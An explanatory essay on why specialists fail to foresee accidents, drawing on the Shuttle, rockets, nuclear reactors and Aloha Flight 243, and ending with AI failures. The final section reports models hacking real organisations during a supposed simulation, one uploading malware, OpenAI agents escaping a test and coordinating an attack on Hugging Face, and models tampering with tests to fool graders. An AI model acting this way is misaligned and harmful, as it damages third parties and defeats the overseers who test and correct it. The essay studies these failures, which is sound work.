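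Before the two Shuttle accidents, NASA's engineers knew that the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster joints, could fail in the cold, and that foam falling off the fuel tank could damage the spacecraft. Managers had seen both problems on flights that returned safely and greatly underestimated them, for reasons that have as much to do with organisations as with engineering. Specialists got the total risk badly wrong even though they had identified both failure modes. Danger this underestimated still counts as unlisted risk, but a longer list of failure modes would not have saved either crew.

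Feynman showed how an estimate can allow for failures nobody has identified. The Shuttle's main engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of operation, 13 of them in the first half of that time and 3 in the second. He guessed that at least one more surprise would occur in the next 250,000 seconds. Each engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, so he put the risk from surprises at about 1 in 500 per engine per mission, not counting problems the engineers already knew about. NASA's managers put the total risk from the engines at 1 in 100,000.

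### New rockets

Thousands of rocket launches provide more evidence than one spacecraft with two accidents. Benjamin and colleagues collected the records of 19 launch systems that entered service between 1957 and 1998. Fifteen of these had flown at least five times by 1999, and 28% of their first five launches failed (21 of 75). Over all 3,665 launches, the failure rate was about 7%. Without the Soyuz family, which accounts for over 40% of those launches, the overall rate is still only 8%.

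The builders of a new rocket may expect it to fail often, so frequent failures don't necessarily mean that they left out much of the risk. Benjamin and colleagues tried to separate known from unlisted risk for three early rockets. No risk assessments existed for these rockets, so they inferred the known risk from the pattern of failures over time. They also looked at how much safer other machines became with use. The early risk was up to 12 times the later risk for hydro-mechanical devices and up to 6 times for US Army equipment. Benjamin and colleagues assumed that better technology had halved the risk and attributed the rest of the reduction to the removal of unlisted risk.

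| System | Ratio of total to listed risk when new |
|---|---|
| Delta rocket | about 1 |
| Atlas rocket | about 3 |
| US Army helicopters, missiles and radar | about 3 |
| Nuclear reactors | 4 to 10 |
| Space Shuttle, just before Challenger | about 5 |
| Hydro-mechanical devices | about 6 |
| Soyuz and Molniya rockets | about 10 |

The two extremes have plausible explanations. Delta's designers started from an older rocket, Thor, which had failed in 5 of its 10 launches in its first year, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. The Soviet Union developed Soyuz and Molniya in a great hurry at the start of the space race. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that the unlisted risk for a new and complex system is typically four times the listed risk, so the total is five times the listed risk. They would use a ratio of about 2 for a familiar design built without much time pressure and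 up to 10 for a very new one built under extreme pressure. The ratio is meant for totals reached by adding up a list of risks, and Hubinger's figure for AI was not reached that way.

Unlisted risk falls as a system makes more flights. Benjamin and colleagues examined four launchers, and the early record of each fits a curve in which total risk halves about every 40 flights. They would stop adding a margin for unlisted risk after about 125 flights, provided the failure rate had levelled off.

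Hamlin found that the Shuttle's risk fell in steps, so the smooth curve is misleading. The risk barely fell over the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with its main causes. The redesign after the Challenger accident cut the risk by about 40%. It rose by about 80% in the late 1990s, when NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam on the fuel tank and more debris began to hit the spacecraft. Changes after the Columbia accident cut it by about 35%. Repeated flights made the Shuttle safer only when engineers learned of a problem and fixed it, and they fixed the two largest problems only after each had killed a crew.

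### Three core melts

By the end of 2012, the world's commercial nuclear reactors had accumulated 15,080 reactor-years (one reactor in service for one year). Three accidents had melted a core, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986 and Fukushima in Japan in 2011. At Rasmussen's rate of 1 in 20,000 reactor-years, the expected number of such accidents was about 0.75.

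If melts happen independently at a steady rate, the Poisson formula gives the probability of each possible count. With 0.75 expected, the chance of no melts is 47%, of one 35% and of two 13%. The rest is the chance of three or more:

1 − e^(−0.75) × (1 + 0.75 + 0.75²/2) ≈ 0.04

Three melts in about 15,000 reactor-years is 1 in 5,000, or four times the predicted rate. If the prediction were right, a result that high would have had a 4% chance, so it is some evidence that the prediction was too low. Benjamin and colleagues get a higher ratio of 10 by counting only the first two accidents, which happened within about 4,000 reactor-years. Stopping the count just after an accident makes the rate look higher than it was.

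Sornette and colleagues, who make a similar comparison, warn that such small numbers cannot support broad conclusions. With three events observed, the usual 95% confidence interval for the expected number runs from about 0.6 to 8.8. The true rate could therefore be slightly lower than Rasmussen's team predicted or almost twelve times as high. The count is also open to argument, because three reactors melted at Fukushima. One tsunami disabled all three, so their melts were not independent. Counting them separately would give five melts, but the formula that puts the chance of five or more at about 0.1% assumes independence and does not apply to them.

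The prediction also covered only some of these reactors. Rasmussen's team studied the water-cooled plants then running in the United States, and the Chernobyl reactor was a Soviet design with a graphite core. Without Chernobyl there are two melts, and the chance of two or more is about 17%, so the record is not very surprising. But the team expected later plants to be safer and warned readers not to apply the figure to plants built over the next 25 years. If they were right, the expected number was below 0.75 and the record is harder to explain by chance.

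It is also hard to decide which accidents were missing from the list. Benjamin and colleagues count only Fukushima as a known risk. They say Rasmussen's team had not allowed for the poor instruments in the control room at Three Mile Island, and that the operators' errors at Chernobyl were outside the scope of any analysis at the time. One known accident in about 15,000 reactor-years is close to the prediction, which would mean the team estimated the listed risk well and missed the rest. But Thomas Pigford, a member of the commission that investigated Three Mile Island, wrote in *Supplemental View* that analysts had already studied and predicted an accident of that type. Rasmussen's team had themselves found that small leaks and human error were among the largest contributors to the risk. Whether Three Mile Island was on the list depends on how much detail an entry needs to count as a match,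 a problem the hospital researchers also had.

For more data, Sornette and colleagues examined 99 nuclear accidents and incidents that each killed someone or cost more than $50,000. Accidents costing over $1 billion had happened about 100 times as often as the risk assessments implied. This probably exaggerates the error, because the recorded losses include lost production and damage to the plant, whereas Rasmussen's team counted the cost of moving people, cleaning up land and keeping contaminated food off the market.

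Despite its faults, the assessment was much better than the opinions it replaced. Thomas Wellock, the agency's historian, writes in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (2021) that nuclear experts had long assumed a meltdown was a one-in-a-million event. Rasmussen himself gave a figure of that size in 1973, before his team had done much work on the fault trees. After that work, the team's draft estimated the chance at 1 in 17,000. The observed rate is about 200 times the experts' assumption and about 4 times the final estimate, so the assessment removed most of the error even though its list of possible failures was incomplete.

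Few people at the time thought the matter settled. In 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission appointed outside reviewers, led by the physicist Harold Lewis. They praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible". *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which compared their findings with those of the electricity industry's research institute, concluded that the estimates were probably too pessimistic and, at worst, too optimistic by a factor of less than 4. Judged by the later record, they were too optimistic by a factor of about 4.

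### Estimates that were too high

Leaving out dangers makes a risk estimate too low, but other mistakes can make it too high. In the 1960s a contractor working from very limited data told the Atomic Energy Commission that a major accident could be as likely as once in 500 years of reactor operation. At that rate there would have been about 30 such accidents by 2012. A second estimate for the commission put the chance between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion per year. Wellock reports that the commission's staff considered both estimates useless.

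*The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* (Jones, 2021) recounts that one early estimate for the Apollo programme had 30 astronauts dying for every 3 who came back, and that a NASA risk assessment put the chance of success at "less than 5 percent". A launch-pad fire killed three astronauts in 1967, but Apollo lost nobody in space and landed on the Moon in six of seven attempts. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success, the probability of six or more successes was about one in ten million. If the 5% referred to the whole programme, the outcome is weaker evidence against the estimate, though still unlikely under it.

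This is partly because the analysts were unsure of the true failure rates, so they deliberately used cautious ones. The effect of that caution compounds across systems. If a mission needs 20 systems to work and each is 99% reliable, it has an 82% chance of success. An analyst who cautiously assumes 90% for each system will estimate 12%.

The estimates may also have been more accurate when analysts made them than they look now. Jones says that after the launch pad fire, awareness of the danger led to an intense effort to make the spacecraft safe. That effort may explain some of the gap between forecast and record, but the record doesn't show how much.

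NASA's administrator feared that such numbers "could do irreparable harm", and the agency stopped producing them. Jones blames that decision for the Shuttle's design, in which the crew sat beside the boosters and could not escape during launch. A better estimate, made earlier, might have led to a safer design. The Shuttle was already flying by 1983, when Weatherwax estimated the risk at 1 in 35, and NASA kept launching it until Challenger was lost.

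## Why some failures are not foreseen

NASA's engineers knew about the problems with the seals and the foam before these destroyed two Shuttles, so preventing those accidents did not require identifying more failure modes. Other failures surprised specialists. Writers on technology and science give four main explanations, which call for different remedies: the specialists lacked imagination, the system was too complex to trace, a well-supported belief was false, or the right possibility had not yet occurred to anyone.

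### Imagination and nerve

In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke divided bad forecasts about technology into failures of nerve and failures of imagination. In a failure of nerve, the forecaster has the relevant facts but refuses to accept what they imply. The astronomer Simon Newcomb claimed to have proved that flight was impossible when the basic facts of aeronautics were already in print. In a failure of imagination, the forecaster reasons correctly from the known facts but does not allow for vital ones that are still undiscovered. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that nobody could ever learn what the stars were made of, but astronomers later found out using the spectroscope, which identifies chemical elements from their light. Ernest Rutherford, whose work helped reveal the structure of the atom, made fun of people who predicted atomic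 power. The first chain reaction started in Chicago in 1942, five years after he died.

Clarke concluded that deep knowledge of a subject can get in the way of imagining its future. The strongest argument for his view is that someone else with much the same facts sometimes sees what the expert missed. In 1933, while Rutherford was still dismissing atomic power, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction, though he did not know which element would sustain one.

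After a surprise, anyone can say that the experts lacked imagination, and often the only evidence is the surprise itself. Lack of imagination explains a failure to foresee something only if there is a separate reason to think that a more imaginative person would have foreseen it. Clarke undermines his own example by saying that no one could have imagined the spectroscope, since a more imaginative Comte would then have missed it too. Comte's avoidable mistake was being overconfident enough to write "never" about a subject in which people were still making discoveries.

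Some of the failures that hospitals missed could have been foreseen with existing knowledge, such as a nurse omitting a dose of antibiotic. In such cases, more people, better prompts or a longer meeting could help people foresee the failure.

Clarke also proposed a law that an eminent older scientist is almost always right when calling something possible and usually wrong when calling it impossible. He supported it with striking cases and did not count the scientists who correctly said that a perpetual motion machine would not work. Even if the law is sound, it concerns only whether something is possible. An expert may be right that a technology could kill everyone and still have no idea how likely that is.

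### Complexity

The sociologist Charles Perrow, in *Normal Accidents* (1999; first published in 1984), thought that some accidents would happen despite any amount of imagination or care in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled, such as nuclear plants. In an *interactively complex* system, parts affect one another in ways that operators don't expect or can't see. In a *tightly coupled* system, one part's failure spreads to others quickly and automatically, so operators have little time to step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because the collapse of its sociology department would not bring down its physics department. An assembly line is tightly coupled but simple, because one stoppage halts the rest of the line in an order that is easy to follow.

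Perrow argued that accidents can arise from combinations of small faults, such as stuck valves and blown fuses, which are always present in large systems. Engineers cannot remove all these faults and normally don't need to, because each is harmless alone. But a plant with 1,000 possible minor faults has 499,500 possible pairs of them and about 166 million sets of three, too many for any team to examine. Suppose a larger system has a billion dangerous combinations, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring in a given year. If they occur independently, the chance of at least one in a year is about 63%. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because he thought they were inevitable in such systems, even if rare.

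His main example was Three Mile Island. In *Anatomy of a Disaster*, Downer (2010) recounts how moisture from a blocked filter tripped the valves that controlled the plant's cooling water. Backup valves happened to be closed, and a tag hanging from a switch hid the light that would have alerted operators. Then a relief valve stuck, and another light showed the wrong position for it. Each fault was ordinary, but the operators could not work out what was happening in time to protect the core.

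Researchers on *high-reliability organisations* replied that some dangerous systems run for years with very few accidents. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, describe this work, which covered two aircraft carriers, American air traffic control, electricity grids and firefighting teams. An organisation qualified if it could have had a catastrophe tens of thousands of times and had not. The researchers credited four habits:

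- leaders give safety as much priority as performance, and everyone agrees on both goals;
- staff can act on their own judgement within a shared culture of reliability;
- the organisation learns from accidents and near misses;
- it keeps plenty of backups.

If these habits keep a complex, tightly coupled system safe, Perrow was wrong to call its accidents inevitable.

Dulac and colleagues, who are engineers, find the reply unconvincing because the organisations studied were not the kind Perrow meant. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft well apart, so a controller has time to correct a mistake. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay landings or send planes elsewhere. The researchers who studied these organisations wrote that staff knew almost everything technical about their work, which is hardly true of people operating an interactively complex system.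 The definition is also too broad. Almost any hazardous plant would meet it, having had tens of thousands of hours in which it could have failed, while the accident rate for carrier landings is fairly high.

They also reject Perrow's pessimism. They think he considered only one way to make a system safer, adding backups and protective devices, which does increase complexity. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium installed for safety broke off, blocked the coolant and caused part of the core to melt. But engineers can also use a less dangerous material, remove unnecessary connections or design plugs that fit only the right socket. They can also limit the harm from accidents they haven't foreseen, as shipbuilders do by providing lifeboats.

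Perrow's case is even weaker as an explanation of why people fail to foresee accidents. According to Pigford, analysts had foreseen the type of accident that happened at Three Mile Island, if not the exact chain of faults. Perrow did not count Challenger, Chernobyl or the chemical leak at Bhopal as normal accidents. *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents* (Perrow, 2011) described even that disaster as commonplace in most respects apart from its size.

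His theory does allow a useful kind of forecast, like the car owner's. Someone who knows that a plant is complex and tightly coupled has reason to expect a serious accident eventually, but can't predict which valves will stick.

### The Aloha accident

Perrow assumed that engineers understand the individual parts of a system but lose track of how they combine. John Downer, another sociologist, thinks they can also be wrong about a single part. He uses the term *epistemic accident* for an accident that happens because a technical belief was false, even though there were good reasons to hold it. His main example is an accident involving an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737.

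On 28 April 1988, Flight 243 had just reached 24,000 feet between two Hawaiian islands when 18 feet of the cabin roof tore away. The rush of air carried a flight attendant, Clarabelle Lansing, out of the aircraft. The pilots landed on Maui, and the other 94 people on board survived.

Boeing's engineers had planned for cracks in the aluminium skin by dividing it into ten-inch squares with reinforcing strips called tear straps. A crack that reached a strap was supposed to turn, so that a small flap of skin would open and let the air out gently. The design allowed for a crack 40 inches long, and engineers believed no crack could grow from invisible to that length between inspections.

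They tested these beliefs. In one test, two 15-inch blades cut into a pressurised section of fuselage, as a broken engine blade might, and the skin flapped open safely. In another, Boeing pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the number of flights it was designed for, and found no major cracks.

The Aloha aircraft had made 89,680 flights, about 60% of the number simulated in the test. But it was 19 years old, it flew in warm, salty air, and the glue between its overlapping sheets of aluminium had failed in places. Salt water seeped in and corroded the metal. The rivets then took loads that the glue should have carried, and small cracks formed around many rivets in the same row. The cracks suddenly joined into one that was too long for the tear straps to stop. The fuselage in the test was new, properly glued and dry. Boeing had counted flights because engineers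 believed that wear depended on the number of flights, so the test could not show that age, salt and bad glue also mattered.

Downer thinks this problem affects every test. A test has to leave out most of the world, and engineers use their existing theories to decide what they can leave out. If a theory is wrong, the test may omit exactly the condition that would have exposed the error. Some false beliefs will therefore survive careful testing and come to light only when something breaks in service. He compares such accidents with Perrow's:

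| | Normal accident | Epistemic accident |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely in | complex, tightly coupled systems | highly innovative systems |
| Chance of the same accident again | very low | high until somebody finds the cause |
| Effect on engineering theory | little or none | forces a revision |
| Use to later designers | small | large |

Epistemic accidents tend to recur because every machine built on the same false belief has the same flaw. When a de Havilland Comet airliner broke up over the Mediterranean in January 1954, investigators could not at first work out why. After a second Comet broke up that April, they discovered that stress was building up at the corners of the square windows.

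The best objection to Downer's use of the Aloha case is that people had plenty of warning. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, blamed the airline's maintenance programme for failing to find the damage (*Aloha Airlines, Flight 243, Boeing 737-200, N73711*). The board reached this verdict by a vote of 4–1 (Los Angeles Times, *Probers Blame Aloha Airline in Fatal Accident*).

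*Aloha Airlines Flight 243, N73711*, an account by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), lists the warnings before the accident. Airlines first reported corrosion in these joints in 1970. Boeing stopped using the design in 1972 and told airlines to inspect for corrosion. In 1974 it told them to look for fatigue cracks too. In 1987, after cracks had appeared in service, Boeing issued an alert covering all the joints. The FAA made inspections compulsory for only two of them, and the roof failed at another. Aloha had already found a 7.5-inch crack along the same joint on a different 737. On the day of the accident, a passenger noticed a crack as she boarded but did not tell the crew.

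Aloha's inspection schedule also looked stricter than it was. The airline gave each aircraft a major inspection every 15,000 flight-hours, while Boeing recommended one every 20,000. But Aloha's flights were so short that its aircraft made about twice as many flights per hour as Boeing had assumed. Fatigue depends more on the number of flights than on hours flown, and Aloha's aircraft made about 50% more flights between inspections than Boeing intended.

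This evidence weakens the claim that nobody could have prevented the accident, but engineers who knew that the joints cracked still did not realise that the cracks could join up and make the tear straps ineffective. The FAA lists confidence in the tear straps among the flawed assumptions, and says that several tests and years of service had seemed to confirm it. This confidence also led regulators to leave this part of the skin out of a programme of special inspections for older aircraft, because they expected any failure there to be safe and obvious. A better airline would probably have found the cracks in time, even if its engineers did not fully understand the danger.

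Downer says that his argument does not depend on the Aloha case. He reasons that if even the best engineering knowledge is uncertain, and some accidents result from false beliefs, then some accidents must be epistemic. This is convincing, but it does not show how common such accidents are. Downer accepts that many accidents, perhaps most, come from avoidable errors by organisations.

### How airliners became safe

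Airliners are about as safe as engineers predict, which is surprising if tests miss so much. American regulators expect a safety-critical system on an airliner to average more than a billion hours between failures. A single copy would have to run for over 114,000 years to show that. Engineers instead test the parts and calculate how unlikely it is that a part and its backup will both fail. The calculation assumes that the two fail independently, the same assumption made about the doorbell's two batteries. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) argues that such calculations should not be accurate enough to support these claims, yet the service record broadly matches them.

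His explanation is that the predictions rest mainly on how earlier aircraft performed, whatever the official paperwork implies. Manufacturers have been refining the same basic airliner for almost seventy years. They adopted electronic flight controls and composite materials only after military aircraft had used them for decades, although both would have saved fuel. They also look for the cause of a crash, for years if necessary, and then change the design. Stable designs help because a lesson about one type of rivet or window is useful only if the next aircraft has similar rivets or windows. Large fleets help too, because rare faults appear only over millions of flights.

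Concorde, the supersonic airliner, lacked this inheritance from earlier designs because it needed new wings, alloys and landing gear. Only 14 entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights in 27 years, with one fatal crash. Downer considers it at least ten times less reliable than ordinary airliners. One crash is weak evidence for that, since the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate of fatal crashes runs from about 1 in 2 million flights to 1 in 9,000. But the record does not support the idea that Concorde was as safe as calculated.

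Nuclear engineers are in a similar position. The world had about 400 working reactors of many different designs in 2011, and builders had adapted even reactors of the same design to their sites. Engineers can therefore learn less about one reactor from experience with another. Downer extends this concern to deep-sea drilling and nuclear deterrence in *Rational Accidents*.

Downer may exaggerate how little airliners have changed. He acknowledges research showing that many aviation engineers regard the switch to composites as a radical innovation. If the engineers are right, manufacturers can sometimes make a large change without starting from nothing, although in this case they had decades of military experience with composites.

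### Possibilities that nobody has conceived

Comte had no theory of the spectroscope, right or wrong. The philosopher Kyle Stanford thinks whole scientific communities are regularly in this position. According to a review by Votsis, Stanford's 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp* argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that fitted the evidence of their day about as well as the theories they accepted.

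Scientists often reason by elimination, ruling out rival explanations and accepting the one that remains. This works only if the true explanation is among those they considered. Konstantinou's seminar handout *Kyle Stanford, "The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives"* (2022) traces this worry to the physicist Pierre Duhem, who asked whether anyone could be sure that no other hypothesis was imaginable. One of Stanford's examples is Charles Darwin, who thought that the parts of a parent's body shed particles that collected in the reproductive organs and built the same parts in the child. Stanford argues that Darwin never seriously considered that parent and child might resemble each other because both had grown from the same inherited material.

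Stanford argues that there are probably serious possibilities that nobody has yet conceived. In his account, scientists who study fundamental questions choose a theory by eliminating the alternatives, but their predecessors' lists of theories repeatedly turned out to be incomplete, and nothing suggests that today's lists are different.

*Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* (2019) disputes the last step, arguing that a general pattern in the history of science is not evidence of a missing alternative in a particular field, and that after enough investigation scientists may have good evidence that none is left. The objection is stronger in engineering than in fundamental physics. Builders have watched masonry bridges fail for centuries, so an inspector who has ruled out all but one of the known causes of a crack can be fairly confident that the remaining one is responsible.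 An engineer working on a new kind of machine has much less reason to be confident in the same inference.

*Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), by the philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, examines how someone should reason after accepting that their list of possibilities is incomplete. In standard probability theory, the possibilities must cover everything that could happen, and their probabilities must add up to 100%. One remedy is to add an entry for "something I have not thought of". But nobody can say much about what this entry contains, so it is hard to judge how likely any piece of evidence would be if that entry were true. Still, people do learn which situations tend to produce surprises, and Steele and Stefánsson think this knowledge should guide their decisions.

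They also argue that learning of a new possibility can change how likely the old ones are relative to each other. They therefore reject the rule that the old possibilities should keep the same proportions, so that something three times as likely as something else stays three times as likely. In one of their counterexamples, a man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working. He thinks an affair far more likely than friendship. Then someone suggests something he had never thought of, that the two are planning his surprise birthday party. This should make him think friendship more likely compared with an affair, because friendship now explains what he saw. Similarly, an engineer who learns of a new failure mode may have to rethink the relative probabilities of the old ones.

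An engineer can estimate the probability of unforeseen failures from the history of similar systems, as Benjamin and colleagues did for new launch systems. When there are no similar systems, Steele and Stefánsson's reasoning supports allowing for surprises but gives no way to estimate how likely they are.

### New technology with few trials

Lack of imagination can affect any technology, old or new, and it is the easiest weakness to reduce. Complexity does not depend on novelty either, since a new device can be simple. The designers of a complicated device can often make its parts less dependent on one another before anyone uses it.

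Mistaken knowledge is more closely tied to novelty, rapid change and a lack of trials. Engineers who build something new have to rely on tests and theory because it has no service record. If the design changes quickly, some of what they learn from one version no longer applies to the next. With few trials, a false belief can also go undetected for a long time by luck. Suppose a flaw causes a failure once in every 1,000 uses. The chance of seeing at least one failure is about 10% in 100 uses, 39% in 500 and 95% in 3,000. If a developer replaces the design after every 500 uses and each version has a different flaw of this kind, most versions will be replaced before their flaw causes a failure.

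Stanford's argument also applies more strongly to a new technology. Before an accident, it may be impossible to tell whether engineers hold a false belief or have failed to conceive of a possibility. One could say that Boeing's engineers held a false belief about tear straps, or that they failed to conceive of small cracks joining up so fast. In either case, better brainstorming would have helped them much less than evidence from an old aircraft in salt air.

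A system can be in heavy use and still have had very few trials under the conditions that would make it dangerous. AI developers, for example, learn quickly about common faults, but they replace their models often, and no amount of routine use shows how a far more capable system would behave. Airliners became safe partly because people could study each wreck and change the aircraft still flying. Nobody could do that after an accident that killed everyone, so any lesson would have to come from smaller failures with the same cause.

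## Which AI failures researchers foresaw and which they missed

AI systems have failed often enough for people to compare the failures with earlier predictions. After a failure, almost any old warning can seem to have described it. Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020), in *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, observe that a harm that seems predictable in hindsight may still have been hard to foresee.

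Under a fair test, a prediction succeeds only if:

- its author published it before the failure;
- it was specific enough that events could have proved it wrong;
- someone who did not know the outcome would agree that it described this kind of failure.

A warning that AI will one day do serious harm does not count as foreseeing a failure, because it has no deadline and rules nothing out. Even specific predictions are hard to grade fairly, since anyone grading them now knows what happened. It helps to work out what a prediction means from its wording alone, and to count the predictions that have not come true as well as those that have.

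### Five problems from 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described five ways a machine learning system could cause an accident. Its main example was an imaginary robot that cleans offices. Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic, was working at Google at the time.

- **Side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
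- **Reward hacking.** The robot earns a reward for seeing no mess, so it shuts its eyes.
- **Limited oversight.** Nobody has time to check all its work, so it learns from cheaper signals, such as whether the user looks happy.
- **Unsafe exploration.** It tries out new ways of mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- **Unfamiliar surroundings.** It learned its job in a factory and uses the same harsh cleaner in an office.

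"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", by Amodei and colleagues, includes an example of reward hacking that had already happened, in which an automatically designed circuit was meant to keep time but instead picked up radio signals from a nearby computer. They predicted that reward hacking would become more common as systems and their surroundings grew more complex. That prediction could have been wrong, because a more capable system might understand better what people wanted and cheat less.

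*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, reports that models from several developers exploited bugs in scoring code to get impossibly high scores. The problem persisted into 2026. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026), by MIRI, an institute that has long warned of extinction from AI, describes agents that tamper with the tests of their work and reason openly about fooling the grader.

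The prediction was correct, but the models understood users' wishes better than the robot did. In the 2016 paper, a loophole looks to the system like any other way to earn a reward. METR found that models cheated even though they could tell that users did not want them to and disavowed cheating when asked.

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) compared three of the five problems with real cases and found the list too narrow. In one case, an Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. The software had not identified her as a pedestrian, and the operator had been looking at a phone. Uber had a way to check on its operators, but managers rarely used it, and the National Transportation Safety Board blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". Raji and Dobbe argue that the 2016 list concentrates on what designers control, such as rewards and training,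 and neglects the people and organisations around the system.

They also discuss a driver who died in 2016 after relying too heavily on Tesla's Autopilot. The crash happened a month before *Concrete Problems* was published, so it does not test the paper's predictions. But automation researchers had described over-reliance by 1997, so one of them could have added it to the list.

### Predictions that could hardly fail

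The same year, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy collected past AI failures in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016; the second author appears to be a joke). He drew a general rule from them: "An AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X." He predicted that joke-writing software would sometimes not be funny, that AI doctors would misdiagnose some patients in ways a human doctor would not, and that a robot on Mars would fall into a crater.

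Most of these predictions could hardly have been wrong. Even the one about the crater, which would be easy to check, has no date. The rule is a sensible reminder to expect failures, but an engineer can't use it to decide which ones to guard against.

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker also predicted that AI failures would become steadily more frequent and more serious, which is easier to check. The AI Incident Database, a public collection based largely on news reports, held just over 400 incidents when *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool* (Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari, 2023) described it, and 869 by January 2025. The increase fits the prediction, but many more people were using AI by then, and the total also depends on how hard people look for incidents. Feffer and colleagues, for example, had students search for missing incidents and submit them as a class exercise. The total also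 depends on how an incident is defined. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), only some definitions include harm that could have happened but did not.

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that capable AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as resources and their own survival, because these help with almost any goal. Even a system whose only goal was to win at chess could use more computers, and it could not win if someone switched it off.

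### Break-ins from a supposed simulation

In July 2026 Anthropic searched its records for tests in which its models had reached the internet by mistake. It eventually found four incidents in which a model had broken into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic examined them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026).

All four happened during exercises that an outside company had built to measure hacking ability. According to its instructions, the model had no internet access and had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from another machine. But a configuration error had left the internet open, and neither company knew.

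The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had found a real company. The company had the same name as the fictional target, so the model assumed it was part of the exercise and continued the attack.
- An internal research model decided that its target was real and stopped. When Anthropic replayed that moment many times, the model stopped in only about 5% of the replays.
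- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it. Early on, it had reasoned that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then persuaded itself that the environment was staged, partly because the calendar showed 2026.

The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic has not yet studied it as closely.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It said the models had believed, arguably with good reason, that they were in a simulation. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what the models had said.

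Several experiments changed Anthropic's view of the Mythos 5 incident. When researchers edited the record of the incident to make it clearer that the environment was real, the model still mostly carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same evidence without the earlier context, were much more likely to conclude that it came from a real system. Anthropic concluded that its models' reasoning had been biased towards continuing and that they had pursued the task recklessly.

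Researchers had predicted much of the general pattern. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues warned that a system outside the conditions of its training "may badly misunderstand its situation" and do harm without realising it. Anthropic suggests a cause of this kind, that its models may be inclined to conclude they are in a simulation because they train largely in simulations. Amodei and colleagues' warning about side effects also fits. One of the 15 systems belonged to a security company that Mythos 5 did not know existed, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's systems.

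Mythos 5 continued as the evidence mounted, so a simple misunderstanding does not fully explain what it did. Anthropic had already seen milder forms of the same behaviour and therefore does not regard the incidents as a new kind of failure. In a business test, for example, one of its models called price-fixing unethical and then justified it. Like NASA with the O-rings, Anthropic knew of the problem but underestimated how bad it could become.

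No similar warning covered how the incidents came about. Anthropic says its testing before release "did not anticipate" them, because it had never tried an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and had no solution within its limits. The 2016 paper had recommended simulation to let a system explore without causing a catastrophe. That advice is still reasonable, since the trouble began when a simulation was not sealed off. But a system that wrongly believes it is in a simulation may take risks it would otherwise avoid. Amodei and colleagues had considered nearly the reverse, a capable system that recognises a trap set by its testers and avoids it while doing harm that is harder to notice.

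Someone could have found the route without new science. Anthropic says it would have helped to check every possible internet connection before the tests and to monitor the tests live. The hospital teams that overlooked the possibility of omitted doses made a similar mistake by not asking what ensured that a routine step happened.

The company had also tried a partial remedy. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with exercises that rewarded the model for giving up on impossible tasks, and another without them. Staff found the second version more usable, and tests showed it behaving only slightly worse, so the company released it, a decision it now calls a mistake.

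In a later simulation of the incident, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. The rates would probably be lower in ordinary use, because the test is designed to provoke bad behaviour.

These incidents lend some support to Omohundro's argument. Mythos 5 tried to obtain money to pay for something it needed to reach its target. But a hacking exercise encourages a model to gain access to things, so it is a poor test of whether systems with other goals would do the same. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to escape oversight. The lack of other goals is consistent with Omohundro's prediction that a system will seek resources to achieve the goal it already has.

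A separate incident was more surprising. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents had coordinated the attack over several days on a message board nobody had authorised. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages there and roughly 700 took part in the attack, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

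Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack had surprised her. She studies AI risk for a living and wrote this the week the investigation came out, so her surprise is better evidence that researchers failed to foresee the attack than a judgement made years later would be. The 2016 problems mostly concern what a single system might do, and give little warning of hundreds of systems working together.

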